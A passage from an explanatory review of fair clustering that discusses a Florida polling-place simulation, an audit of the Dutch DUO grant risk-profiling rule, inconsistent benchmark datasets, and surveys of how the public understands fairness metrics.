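| Sites | Median miles: white, Black | Median relative to school or library: white, Black | Longest distance (miles) |
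| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual sites in 2020 | 0.92, 0.66 | 1.09, 1.24 | 35.3 |
| Social fairness | 0.68, 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 24.3 |
| k-center | 0.94, 0.71 | not reported | 16.3 |
| k-center with capped load | 1.20, 0.87 | 1.42, 1.80 | 27.4 |

K-center more than halved the longest distance, but the median voter of either race was slightly farther from a polling place than before. With the cap, the gap between Black and white voters in relative distance grew from 0.15 to 0.38. The last question on the list is worth asking because an algorithm that treats every voter as an individual can widen a racial gap, and only comparing the races will reveal it. Part of the deterioration may be due to the algorithm, whose guarantee allows distances up to 49 times the optimum. Abbasi and colleagues did not test neighbourhood fairness, which accounts for density and might have done better.

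A perfect social fairness score of 1.00 means only that the median voter would travel about as far to vote as to the nearest school or library. This is less impressive because schools and libraries were themselves candidate sites. If a neighbourhood also has poor access to schools and libraries, the measure hides the problem, as Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the median distance in miles fell by more than a quarter for both races. In Glades County, the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed racial groups fell from 6.26 to 1.21 miles.

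However, the study is a simulation, and nobody has voted at these sites. It measures straight-line distance, ignores existing precincts and leaves out public transport, childcare and time off work. Social fairness also doesn't limit queues, and adding the same cap of 1.5 times the average load would have required 690 more polling places in Florida.

### An audit of a system in use

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency DUO scored students on the risk that they were receiving a grant they were not entitled to. Its algorithm was a simple rule with three inputs, and it gave higher scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in the high-risk category, and nobody noticed for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

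*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether clustering could have revealed this without data on students' backgrounds. The tool starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk classification varies most. It finds clusters in one part of the data, then uses another part to test whether the most extreme cluster differs from the rest, correcting for the number of clusters tested. Without both the separate test data and the correction, such a tool too often reports bias where there is none.

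The cluster with the highest bias contained more students in vocational education, more who lived near their parents and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This profile matched the students who had been disadvantaged, according to national statistics. The match is encouraging, but the profile largely repeats the inputs of DUO's own rule, so any search for students with high scores would find the same characteristics. The link to migration background came from aggregated figures from the national statistics office. Without them, an auditor would have known whom the rule flagged but not that it discriminated indirectly. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for experts. The auditors used clustering to look for bias in DUO's rule, so the case provides little evidence about how group-fair or individually fair clusterings perform in use.

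### Old data and arbitrary choices

Most tests of fair clustering use a few public data sets, none of which records a decision based on a cluster. *Adult* comes from 1994 US Census Bureau data, *Census 1990* from the 1990 US census, and *Bank* from records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. These data sets are still standard. *Fair Model-based Clustering* (2026) uses Adult, Bank and a set of Taiwanese credit card records. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* uses versions of all four data sets and hospital data on diabetes. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) uses Adult and Bank along with newer sets, including one from the American Community Survey.

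Papers that name the same dataset may use different versions of it. Adult has 32,561 records in two of these papers and 48,842 in the third. When marital status is the sensitive attribute, the highest possible balance on Bank in *Fair Model-based Clustering* is 0.19 with three groups and 0.65 with two. It is 0.47 in *Fast and effective algorithms*, which keeps only married and single customers in its larger sample. A balance of 0.4 on Bank is therefore impossible where the maximum is 0.19, easy where it is 0.65, and fairly demanding where it is 0.47.

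Dickerson and colleagues also object that researchers often leave out some features without giving a reason, try a range of cluster counts without asking how many clusters the data really contain, and apply both k-means and hierarchical clustering to the same records. The diabetes data are a particularly poor choice for group proportions because differences between ethnic groups or between the sexes may be medically informative, and forcing every cluster to have the same mix could hide them from a doctor.

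This also limits what we can conclude from the theorems on incompatible rules and the unbounded price of fairness, which rest on worst cases. Dickerson and colleagues think these theorems may be too pessimistic about real data. To check, researchers would need data from actual school assignments or customer segmentations, including what happened to the people in each cluster. Such data are hard to get because they are sensitive and belong to schools, hospitals and companies.

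### Asking the people concerned

Utility differs from person to person, so an obvious way to learn about it is to ask people. The available surveys mostly concern other kinds of decision. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether members of the American public understood a fairness rule they were given. In the first survey, 147 people read about demographic parity, another name for statistical parity, and answered 6.2 of nine questions correctly on average. People who said they had applied only the stated rule scored 7.1, while those who had used their own idea of fairness scored 4.9.

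A second survey, of 349 people, compared four fairness rules for hiring. More educated people understood the rules better. The hardest rule to understand was about how often an employer turns down qualified candidates from each group. People who understood a rule less well tended to object to it less. An organisation that explains its fairness rule badly may therefore hear few complaints and mistake that for approval.

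The participants came from an online panel and had nothing at stake, and Saha and colleagues did not ask about clustering. Group proportions in clusters are about as simple as demographic parity, so people could probably judge them. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that people would understand or accept equitable clustering, given what it can do. It may be better to ask residents or applicants about results, such as whether they would accept a journey 3 km longer for a mixed school, or a less suitable representative so that someone else gets a better one. Their answers would also give the analyst a defensible value for *w* or λ.
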